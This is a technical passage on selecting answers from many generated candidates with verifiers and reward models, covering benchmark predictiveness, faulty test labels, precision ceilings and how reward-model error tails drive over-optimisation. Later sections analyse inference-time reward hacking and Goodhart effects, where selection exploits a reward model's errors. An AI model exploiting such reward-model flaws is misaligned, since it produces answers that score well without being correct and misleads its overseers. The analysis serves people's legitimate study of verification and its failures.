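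On this evidence, reward models give higher scores to the stronger generator's answers, both right and wrong. Such a shift does not affect best-of-N with a single generator, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. It does affect which answers pass a fixed acceptance threshold and how answers rank in a pool that mixes two generators, where the stronger one's wrong answers could outrank the weaker one's correct answers. The check also covers only a lenient threshold, which 90% of correct answers pass, so it does not establish that the highest-scoring wrong answers are equally rare for both generators.

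The same shift could explain part of what Zhou and colleagues saw. Their verifiers also accepted slightly more of the strong generators' correct answers, as they would if they had become more lenient. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one point on the ROC curve, which isn't enough to distinguish leniency from a loss of discrimination. If a judge can return a probability instead, the builder can draw the whole curve and tell which occurred. Unit tests can't be adjusted this way. The error rates depend on both the verifier and the generator, so a builder who replaces the generator has to measure them again.

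### Reward-model benchmarks as predictors

Measuring every reward model this way would take a lot of work, so most builders start from a public benchmark. A typical benchmark pairs each prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer, and the score is how often the reward model rates the preferred one higher. Because both answers are to the same prompt, this score estimates AUC within questions, but for the benchmark's answers rather than the builder's.

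The older benchmarks differ in what they count as preferred. According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick and colleagues, 2024) has two parts. One takes prompts from existing tests with known answers and has the reward model pick from more than two candidates. The other uses new prompts from people and checks whether the model agrees with human preferences between pairs of responses. Malik and colleagues caution that the benchmarks' correlations with later results are hard to compare, because each depends on the tasks chosen.

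RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The remaining category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model should rank every right answer above every wrong one.

To test whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model selects, Malik and colleagues drew 16 candidates per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They used each of 113 reward models to select the best candidate. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Correlations were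 lower for IFEval, which tests following exact instructions, and PopQA, which tests factual knowledge.

This is the best evidence that a benchmark can predict best-of-N results, but it is narrower than the 0.87 figure suggests. All the candidates came from one small model, and the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality. A benchmark that easily separates bad reward models from good ones may be little help in distinguishing the top five, which are the ones a builder is choosing between. Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning, the other main use of reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models after training.

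How well a benchmark tracks selection results also depends on who labels it. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, compared 26 of them by best-of-32 selection. A human-labeled benchmark tracked those results better than RewardBench did, and better than versions of the same benchmark labeled by GPT-4o.

More recent work gives less reason for confidence that benchmark scores predict best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its scores and best-of-N results, and 0.09 for two rival benchmarks. These values could come from ranking only six reward models. If so, 0.26 is indistinguishable from no correlation.

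*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains reward models for images and text, found that a reward model with higher preference accuracy is not always better at best-of-N selection. Retraining a reward model on verified outputs from the generator in use improved its selection of image captions but lowered its benchmark score. The paper recommends testing a reward model on how well it picks the best sample from the generator it will be used with.

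Some benchmarks now test something closer to selection. *RMGAP* (2026) reports accuracy on pairs and also on picking the one preferred answer out of four, where a reward model fails if it scores any of the other three higher. If a model ranked the preferred answer above each of the others 90% of the time, independently, it would rank it above all three about 73% of the time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found such a drop for language-model judges of research agents, which were less accurate when picking the sound run from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed run at a time.

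A verifier that is much better than another in one subject can be worse in a different subject. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduces Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. In Iyengar's comparison, selecting the candidate with the highest Weaver score reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On the science questions of GPQA, Weaver reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. A public benchmark is good enough for shortlisting verifiers, but the final choice needs a labelled pool from the builder's own questions.

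### When the labels are wrong

All of these measurements depend on the labels being correct. In software, the labels usually come from running tests, which are as fallible for labeling as they are for verifying. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct code.

Tests that reject correct patches make a good verifier look worse than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 patches are correct and the benchmark's tests reject 6 of those. A perfect verifier accepts exactly those 30, but the labels count only 24 of them as correct, so its measured precision is 80% and its measured false positive rate is 6/76, or 8%. A worse verifier that copied the tests' mistakes would get a perfect score. Anyone using these labels to choose between the two would pick the worse one, and a verifier trained on the labels may learn the same mistakes.

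Tests can miss errors and accept wrong code. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A solution that also dropped everything after the decimal point passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones. Stroebl and colleagues point out that such gaps can't be detected when the same tests act as both verifier and benchmark. Every solution the verifier accepts then also passes the benchmark, so the measured false positive rate is always zero.

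Extended tests can also be wrong. On 28 MBPP tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that every solution that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers, so they removed those tasks. Anyone building a verifier can look for questions where it accepts candidates from several generators and the labels reject all of them. Somebody should read those questions before concluding that the verifier is wrong. Dropping them automatically would be a mistake, because the verifier really will be wrong on some of them.

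A passing run can also be poor in ways that the label doesn't capture. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, graded 1,136 passing runs by the OpenHands coding agent, run with eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They compared the steps of each run with those of other successful runs on the same task. They classed 10.7% of the runs as "Lucky Passes", with signs such as repeated blind retries, edits that broke earlier work, or no checking of the result. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

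Those figures measure how the agent worked, and a patch from a messy run may be correct, so it would be wrong to subtract 10.7% from a coding agent's accuracy or relabel those candidates as failures. The cutoff for "Lucky" is also partly a convention, since Sahoo and colleagues took it from the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot. The grades are more useful for deciding which patches to read. A builder who can check only a few dozen passing patches by hand could start with those from the messiest runs, and add a random sample of the others to find out whether the messy ones are wrong more often.

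## Finding out which of the two is the limit

A labelled pilot gives the generator's accuracy and the verifier's true and false positive rates for each question. Iyengar derives a formula that uses these three numbers to calculate the accuracy of the selected answer at any N. A builder can use it to work out whether more candidates or a better verifier would help more before committing to either.

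### Selected accuracy from three measured rates

The formula describes a system that draws N candidates, returns one of the accepted ones at random, and abstains if the verifier accepts none. An abstention counts as a failure. Here p is the generator's accuracy on the question, t is the verifier's true positive rate, and f is its false positive rate. A single candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

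Picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as shuffling the pool and taking the first accepted one. The candidate in position i wins if the verifier rejects the i − 1 before it, which has probability (1 − s)ⁱ⁻¹, and then accepts it. Adding up the chances of a correct winner over all positions gives

$$S_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a(1-s)^{i-1} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction a/s is the verifier's precision on this question, and the bracket is the probability that it accepts at least one candidate. Drawing more candidates moves the bracket closer to 1 but doesn't change a/s, so selected accuracy rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling, but never exceeds it. Rejection sampling with a cap of N draws follows the same formula because it also returns the first accepted candidate.

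A hard question with p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a = 0.045, s = 0.14 and a ceiling of 32%. The last two columns of the table give the gain, in percentage points, from doubling the pool and from halving the false positive rate.

| N | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Doubling N adds | Halving f adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 11.7% | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 25.0% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
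| 20 | 64.2% | 30.6% | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| 40 | 87.1% | 32.1% | 0.1 | 15.6 |

With three candidates, the verifier accepts nothing 64% of the time, so the system mostly needs more candidates. With twenty, it accepts something 95% of the time, but about two thirds of what it accepts is wrong. With the same generator and verifier, adding candidates helps more up to 10 candidates, and improving the verifier helps more from 11 on. Calling a verifier "the bottleneck" therefore makes little sense without giving the number of candidates.

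Each draw multiplies the remaining distance to the ceiling by 1 − s, so the system reaches 95% of its ceiling after about 3/s draws, which is 21 here. The builder can estimate s without labels, because s is the share of candidates that the verifier accepts.

Iyengar proved that false acceptances lower the accuracy of the selected answers by at most N times f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the verifier's false positive rate. With ten candidates, a verifier that accepts one in a thousand wrong answers lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, so improving its false positive rate is not urgent.

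### The doubling test

The same comparison works on real data, without assuming that the formula holds:

1. Compute selected accuracy at the current N and at 2N from the labelled pilot. This takes at least 2N candidates per question, and preferably several times that.
2. Score the same candidates with a better verifier that is actually available, such as a longer test suite or a larger judge, and compute selected accuracy at the current N again.
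3. Compare the two gains.

A builder without a second verifier can use the selection gap at the current N, which is how much a perfect verifier would gain. At N = 3 in the table, the gap is 2.6 points and doubling the pool adds 7.4, so doubling gains more than any verifier could. At N = 20, the gap is about 34 points and doubling adds 1.5. The size of the gap doesn't by itself show that a better verifier would gain more, since a real verifier closes only part of it, but closing a twentieth would be enough to gain more than doubling.

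The builder has to calculate the ceiling for each question and then average the results. Suppose the generator solves half the questions 80% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with the same t and f as before. The two ceilings are 97% and 8%, so the ceiling for the whole set is 53%. Putting the average accuracy of 40.5% into the formula would give 86%, and the builder would keep adding candidates to reach an accuracy that they can't deliver.

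The gains from more candidates and from a better verifier can also both be close to zero. If the generator almost never solves a question, doubling a pool of practical size adds almost nothing, and a better verifier has no correct answer to select. Improving the result then requires a different generator.

In Iyengar's data on real judges, the verifier matters more as the pool grows. On GPQA, replacing one judge call with a majority of nine added 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, the same switch changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The extra calls made a better verifier only on GPQA, which is a good reason to run the second step with the actual replacement rather than assume that f halves.

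### Scored verifiers and the top of the ranking

Best-of-N has no fixed acceptance threshold. As N grows, the winning score climbs, and the verifier's behaviour at ever stricter thresholds decides the outcome. Dorner and colleagues proved that the accuracy of best-of-N on one question approaches

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \text{accuracy} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + 1 - p}$$

where r is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. The slope measures how many times likelier a correct candidate is than a wrong one to pass the strictest thresholds. With p = 0.05, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 32%, as in the example above, and a slope of 50 gives 72%. A slope of 1 gives 5%, the same as returning a random candidate. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%. Rejection sampling approaches the same limits as its threshold rises.

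According to Iyengar, accept-or-reject selection depends on average precision among the accepted candidates, whereas reranking depends on precision at the very top of the scores. Either one can be higher. For patches on SWE-bench Verified, with 16 candidates, returning the highest-scoring patch beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points.

Results from small pools provide very little information about this limit. With two candidates, best-of-N is right if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it scores higher. Its accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC, which depends on the area under the whole ROC curve, not on the slope at its origin.

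Two invented verifiers illustrate the problem. Both have an AUC of 0.9, and the generator's accuracy is again 5%. Verifier A gives the same high score to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the same low score to the rest. Verifier B gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones, but can't distinguish the remaining correct answers from wrong ones. Ties are broken at random.

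| N | Best-of-N with A | Best-of-N with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 30.6% | 56.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 98.3% |

Their accuracies at N = 3 are too close to distinguish with a test set of a few hundred questions, but at N = 100 one is three times as accurate as the other.

Dorner and colleagues found two verifiers whose best-of-N accuracy on question 58 of the GSM8K test set was almost identical up to N = 3 and then diverged. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the verifiers were language models that reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. Their ROC curves were similar at lenient thresholds but had different slopes near the origin. Over the whole test set, Qwen3-4B and the much larger Qwen3-32B also did equally well as verifiers at low compute, but a gap opened as compute increased.

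They also proved that measuring best-of-N accuracy up to some N doesn't determine its limit as N grows. For any verifier whose limit is below 100%, another verifier could match the measurements as closely as one likes and then rise to 100%, and a third could match them and then fall to zero. Requiring ROC curves to be concave rules out the fall to zero, because accuracy then can't decrease with N, but it still leaves no useful upper bound.

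That is a worst case over all conceivable verifiers, and short forecasts are much more accurate in practice. Iyengar fitted a power law to best-of-N results from six attempts per SWE-bench Verified issue, and it missed by 1.6 points on average for pools of up to 16. Long forecasts can be less accurate. With a simulated accept-or-reject verifier that passed 10% of wrong answers, a power law fitted to 32 candidates predicted continued growth and missed by 7.6 points on average for pools of up to 8,192. Fitting the success formula instead reduced the average error to 1.9 points.

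The formula loses its advantage with scored verifiers because a pilot contains so few of the candidates that matter. Iyengar's model overestimated best-of-16 accuracy on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points when it used the observed scores, and underestimated it by 7.4 points when a bell-shaped tail replaced the observed one. It takes several thousand wrong answers to measure a threshold that only one in a thousand of them passes. Measuring the gain from a pool of hundreds of candidates therefore probably requires running the verifier on pools of that size.

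### Evidence that the verifier is often the limit

In the mathematics experiments of *Large Language Monkeys*, selection stopped improving long before generation did. Increasing the number of candidates per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by over 15 points. The largest accuracy gain from voting or a reward model over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the selection gap for that method grew from 42 points to 57.

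Majority voting inherently plateaus at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. A builder can estimate this ceiling by counting such questions in the pilot. Iyengar's figure of about 43% for voting on the same samples is an estimate of this ceiling.

The reward model scored each candidate separately and could in principle have put a rare correct solution first, so the same limitation does not explain its plateau. But it was an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the plateau is weak evidence about the reward models a builder would use now.

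Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, found the same pattern with a verifier trained for the task. Their 441 geometry problems come with a written description of the diagram, and an existing symbolic solver had failed on 406 of them. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B generated 16 solutions to each problem, and a second model of the same size estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The system then chose an answer by a vote weighted by those probabilities.

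| | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60.32% | 68.93% |
| Weighted vote | 37.87% | 37.99% |
| Selection gap | 22.45 points | 30.94 points |

Doubling the number of candidates added 8.6 points of coverage and 0.1 points of selected accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter generator raised coverage by another 2.8 points and selected accuracy by 0.6, which is within the margin of error. On a different set of 184 hard problems, replacing the 7-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%. This isn't a clean doubling test, because the candidate and verifier changes were made on different problems, but it also suggests that the verifier is the limit.

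Yue and Qu also sorted the covered problems by how many of the 16 candidates were correct. When only one was correct, best-of-16 chose it 14.8% of the time and the weighted vote 4.9% of the time. The vote did worse than the 6.3% expected from choosing at random, because a single correct candidate has to outweigh every group of candidates that agree on a wrong answer. When three or more were correct, the weighted vote did better, choosing a correct answer 75.6% of the time compared with about 67.7% for best-of-16. Much of the coverage added by a larger pool comes from problems with one or two correct candidates, which these rules handle worst.

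Part of this gap may be impossible for any verifier to close. GPT-5.4 read one solution with the correct answer for each of 195 covered problems, without knowing that the answer was correct, and judged the reasoning sound in only 12. A human check of 20 of these verdicts agreed with all of them. About 12% of the rejections involved facts about the diagram that the text didn't fully settle, so the true number of sound solutions may be somewhat higher. Still, a verifier that checked the reasoning carefully would correctly reject most of these solutions.

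### Weak models and the precision ceiling

Stroebl and colleagues used the ceiling to compare generators. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the verifier, no number of samples lets the weak model catch up. They tested this on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, using the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which answers were correct. Several models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

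Poor tests on a large minority of tasks caused most of this. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed the original tests were correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier and people wrote all the tests, so the particular ranking is outdated. The inequality applies to any pair of models, and a builder can check it by running a pilot with the weak model and getting one answer per question from the strong one.

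So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. Stroebl and colleagues also used a score that gave one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of four points, the best cap on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though the score didn't penalize making more attempts.

The cap on draws comes from mixing easy and hard questions. On any single question, every draw has the same expected reward, which is the probability of an acceptance multiplied by a fixed positive or negative amount, so the best policy is either to keep drawing or not to start. In a mix, the system answers the easy questions in the first draw or two. The questions still open after that are mostly hard, and an acceptance on them is less likely to be right.

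The rates that Stroebl and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B can be used to calculate how the share of correct answers among those that pass the tests changes with each attempt. They classed 58% of tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Among answers that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct. This share falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and approaches 37% with further attempts.

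If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, another attempt raises the expected score only if the chance that a newly accepted answer is correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. A penalty of four raises the threshold to 80% and allows one attempt. A penalty of ten raises it to 91%, and the system shouldn't answer at all. Stroebl and colleagues' model gives the same result for almost every generator they tried.

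The decline was sharp for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore benefit from more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

Human checks of mathematical solutions show the same decline. Rao, Yu and colleagues (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026) sorted problems by how many samples the generator needed before the verifier had accepted at least one and rejected at least one. Human experts then regraded a random selection of the accepted solutions.

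| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions judged wrong by experts | Judged wrong by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 12.6% |

Rao and colleagues explain the rise with a simplified model that assumes a problem needing N attempts has a pass rate of exactly 1/N and that the false positive rate is the same for every problem. The model predicts a much steeper rise than they observed. In this model, a false positive rate that makes 28% of accepted answers wrong at two attempts would make 84% wrong at four. Some problems probably needed four attempts because of bad luck, and the false positive rate surely varies between problems.

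They were choosing training examples, and much of their concern was with right answers reached by bad reasoning, so the percentages may not carry over to a reranking system that only needs the right answer. The last column still matters for reranking, because it shows that Qwen2.5-72B found only about a quarter of the errors that the experts found. If such a judge labelled a pilot, the estimated precision ceiling would be far too high, and a builder relying on the doubling test would then add candidates when the system needed a better verifier.

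### Where the generator is the limit

A proof checker accepts no incorrect proofs, so f is zero, the ceiling a/s is 100%, and selected accuracy becomes 1 − (1 − tp)ᴺ. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote proofs for 130 competition problems stated in Lean, a formal proof language, and with enough samples it overtook a single attempt by GPT-4o. The selection problem that held the same model near 41% on MATH did not arise here. The only ways to improve such a system are to draw more candidates, use a better generator, or give the checker enough time to finish on correct proofs.

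Competitive programming can come close to this even with ordinary tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests problems. The verifier was each problem's public tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. On most problems, the public tests accepted no wrong program. Three generators from 2024, the largest being Llama-3-70B-Instruct, produced no correct program for most of the problems.

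The success rate on held-out problems was 2.9% with a budget equivalent to 4 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, 7.1% with 16, 11.0% with 64 and 15.3% with 256. Each quadrupling added about 4 points, with no sign of levelling off. The best allocation in hindsight reached only 16.5%. A perfect verifier would have removed few wrong acceptances, so nearly all the remaining failures came from the generators.

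Tests that reject correct solutions can also leave a problem with no successes. *Large Language Monkeys* found that 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution the dataset lists as correct. A builder should run a known correct solution through the tests before concluding that the generator is at fault.

When the false positive rate f is zero on most questions but high on others, the average curve can also approach its limit very slowly, as Iyengar showed. Questions with a high f reach their ceiling after a few draws, while those with an f near zero keep improving for thousands. The average can therefore still be rising at N = 1,000 when the verifier has already failed on a good share of the questions, so plotting the two groups separately is useful.

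### Whether larger pools make checking easier

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao et al., 2025) claims that drawing more candidates makes verification easier. If this is right, a ceiling calculated from a small pilot is too low, and doubling the pool helps more than the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that, on a given question, whether one candidate is correct and accepted does not affect the others. Under this assumption, t and f are the same in a pool of 5 and a pool of 500. Independent sampling satisfies it if the verifier scores each candidate alone. Duplicate answers from independent draws are consistent with the assumption, because a common wrong answer that the verifier accepts only raises f for that question. Duplicates make the formula inaccurate when a builder uses one f for all questions, or when candidates are copied from one another. Iyengar mentions duplicated answers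 as a dependence that the formula leaves out.

Even so, choosing can become easier as the pool grows. When a pool contains a correct answer, the invented verifier B returns a correct one 85% of the time at N = 5, 88% at N = 20 and 99% at N = 100. Verifier A, also invented and with the same AUC, does so 76%, 48% and 32% of the time. B improves without any change to the verifier itself because some correct solutions are clear enough to earn its highest score, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. This fits the formula of Dorner and colleagues without adjustment. The effect occurs only for verifiers that are very reliable at the top of their range.

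The stronger version of the claim is that the verifier judges each candidate better when it can see the others, because a disagreement between two solutions shows which step to check. This breaks the independence assumption, since f now depends on N, and so the ceiling changes. The ceiling would have to rise a long way to make a difference on the hard question from the start of this section, where reaching 90% requires an f of about 0.5%. Comparison could also raise f, because a verifier that reads the candidates together may be more likely to accept a mistake that most of them share.

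Yue and Qu tried two methods of this kind. On easier geometry problems, a selector that read four solutions together chose correctly 82.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a weighted vote over separate scores. Training the verifier to rank solutions to the same problem gained 4.9 points on one set and lost 9.2 on another. These results come from pools of four solutions and models of this size, so they can't rule out a benefit for a strong verifier with hundreds of candidates, but they don't support assuming one.

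A builder can tell the two explanations apart by having the verifier judge the same labelled candidates in pools of 8 and again in pools of 64. If the false positive rate drops in the larger pools while the true positive rate holds, comparing more candidates is helping the verifier, and the pilot has to use pools as large as the finished system's. If both rates stay the same and accuracy still rises with N, the verifier's highest scores were already reliable.

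## How a reward model's errors reach the chosen answer

A reward model's score combines a candidate's quality with the model's error. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because the candidate is good or because the model overrated it. Whether a larger pool helps depends on which of these more often produces the very highest scores.

### Why the winning score is too high

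In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In their simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The same calculation gives 1.54 for ten options and 2.51 for a hundred.

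The winner's score is therefore a poor measure of a system's quality, and a worse one as N grows. But a winner with an inflated score can still be a good choice. Suppose the candidates' true quality also varies, with the same normal distribution as the errors. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is then quality and half is error. With 100 candidates, the winner's score is about 3.5 above average and its true quality is about 1.8 above average. With ten, its true quality is only about 1.1 above average, so the larger pool still gives better answers.

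Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to one of the paper's figures confirms that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because a clearly better option can be chosen without an error in its favor.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, the analyst pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls harder on noisier ones. This can change which candidate best-of-N picks only if some scores are noisier than others, because equally noisy scores all shrink in the same proportion and keep their order.

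### Accuracy at each rank

A reward model's errors need not be normal, or equally large for every candidate. To find out what they do to the chosen answer, a builder can ask how often the candidates at each rank are correct. Let u be the share of candidates that a given candidate outscores, so that u = 0.98 is the 98th percentile, and let Q(u) be the share of candidates at that rank that are correct. Selected accuracy with N candidates is then

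$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

A candidate at rank u outscores another random candidate with probability u, so it outscores all N − 1 others with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging Q over this density gives the accuracy of the returned answer.

When N is 1, every rank has the same weight and V is the generator's own accuracy. When N is 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. As N grows, V approaches the value of Q at the top rank. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing that order has no effect on V. The formula holds for one question, or for a whole test set if Q is averaged over its questions.

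*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to diagnose reward models and credits the derivation to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper also formally defined inference-time reward hacking (over-optimisation caused by selection alone) and proved conditions under which it must eventually occur.

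Here is an invented example. Q rises in a straight line from 0.2 for the lowest-scoring candidates to 0.8 at the 98th percentile, but above that it is only 0.1, because most of the top 2% are polished wrong answers. The integral works out to

$$V(N) = 0.1 + 0.98^N\left(0.1 + 0.6\,\frac{N}{N+1}\right)$$

The last column of the table shows what would happen if Q stayed at 0.8 in the top 2%.

| N | Chance that the winner is from the top 2% | Selected accuracy | Without the defect |
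|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Accuracy peaks at six candidates. A seventh would add 1.1 points by moving the winner up the rising part of the curve, but it would lose 1.2 points because the winner would fall in the defective top 2% more often. By 32 candidates, the system is less accurate than picking a candidate at random.

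The defect lowers AUC, the usual summary of a verifier, only from 0.70 to 0.68. A difference that small could easily go undetected on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

Gui and colleagues proved that the curve of V can't have more turns than the curve of Q. If Q never falls, extra candidates never reduce accuracy. If Q rises and then falls, V has a single peak, so once adding a candidate stops helping, adding more won't help either. But an average over easy and hard questions can have several turns even if each question's curve has only one.

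A defect that changes Q only within the top share δ of scores changes V(N) by at most N times δ. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore lower V(N) by at most one percentage point with ten candidates, but it can decide most of the choices with several thousand.

### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error that doesn't depend on the quality. Suppose also that correct answers have a quality of 1, wrong answers have a quality of 0, and the generator is right 20% of the time. A candidate that scores 4 is then either a correct answer with an error of 3 or a wrong answer with an error of 4.

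If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, an error of 3 is 33 times as likely as an error of 4. The score therefore raises the odds that the candidate is correct from 1:4 to about 8:1. Other error distributions give very different odds. The table shows the probability that a candidate with a given score is correct.

| Errors | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Limit at the top |
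|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 53% | 89% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 39% | 27% | 20% |
| Gaussian, twice as wide for wrong answers | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

With Gaussian errors, each additional unit of error is less likely by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. Best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, but slowly, because the top score rises slowly.

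Laplace errors fall off exponentially on both sides. An error one unit larger is always rarer by the same factor, here 2.7, so a score of 10 is no better evidence than a score of 2. Accuracy rises to a plateau as candidates are added.

Student-t errors are heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. An error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. With enough candidates, accuracy therefore returns to the generator's average of 20%. If reranking a few candidates beats choosing at random, accuracy must rise before it falls.

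The errors in the last row have no heavy tails, but accuracy there ends lower than in any other row and below that of a random choice. The reward model's errors are larger on wrong answers, so wrong answers receive the most extreme scores, including the highest.

Gui and colleagues proved these four outcomes for any quality measure with an upper and lower limit, and simulated them with pools of up to 512 candidates. With one kind of heavy-tailed error, a better reward model delays the decline in quality but doesn't prevent it. When they raised the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, quality peaked at 32 candidates instead of 12, and the loss after the peak shrank by about 40%.

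Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already contrasted light and heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assumed that quality has no upper limit and calculated the average quality of outputs that score above a rising threshold, which corresponds to increasingly strict rejection sampling. If the errors have much heavier tails than the quality, the average quality returns to that of the unselected outputs. If the errors' tails fall off faster than exponentially, as Gaussian tails do, the average quality grows without limit. They mainly studied training on a reward model, where they found a similar contrast. Gui and colleagues later added the plateau and the case of uneven errors.

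Kwa and colleagues assume in both of their threshold results that error and quality are independent, but they say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. The last row of the table shows how much the assumption matters. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where errors were larger on bad answers, the reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but accuracy still peaked at 32 candidates and then fell a long way.

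Independence can fail in this way when a reward model was trained on many correct solutions but only some of the many kinds of wrong ones. Its scores for wrong answers will then probably vary more than its scores for correct ones. A verifier with this fault could still appear very accurate when tested on typical candidates.

### From a simulated true reward to real reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known early experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge the chosen answer at every number of candidates, N, would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used these to choose answers, and measured the chosen answers' gold scores. As N grew, the smaller models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

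They fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the system's outputs from the generator's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

This curve falls much more gently than the gain in the worked example with the defective top 2%. If the gain peaks at 100 candidates, the formula gives 92% of the peak gain at 1,000 candidates and reaches zero at about five million. A smooth curve with two constants can't describe a sudden drop near the top of the ranking, so a builder can't use it to rule one out.

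The gold model was also a reward model, so the experiment measured disagreement between two reward models rather than wrong answers. Part of the paper's theory has held up better. The equal split between quality and error in the normal example follows from an identity in the paper, and Kwa and colleagues generalised one of its consequences.

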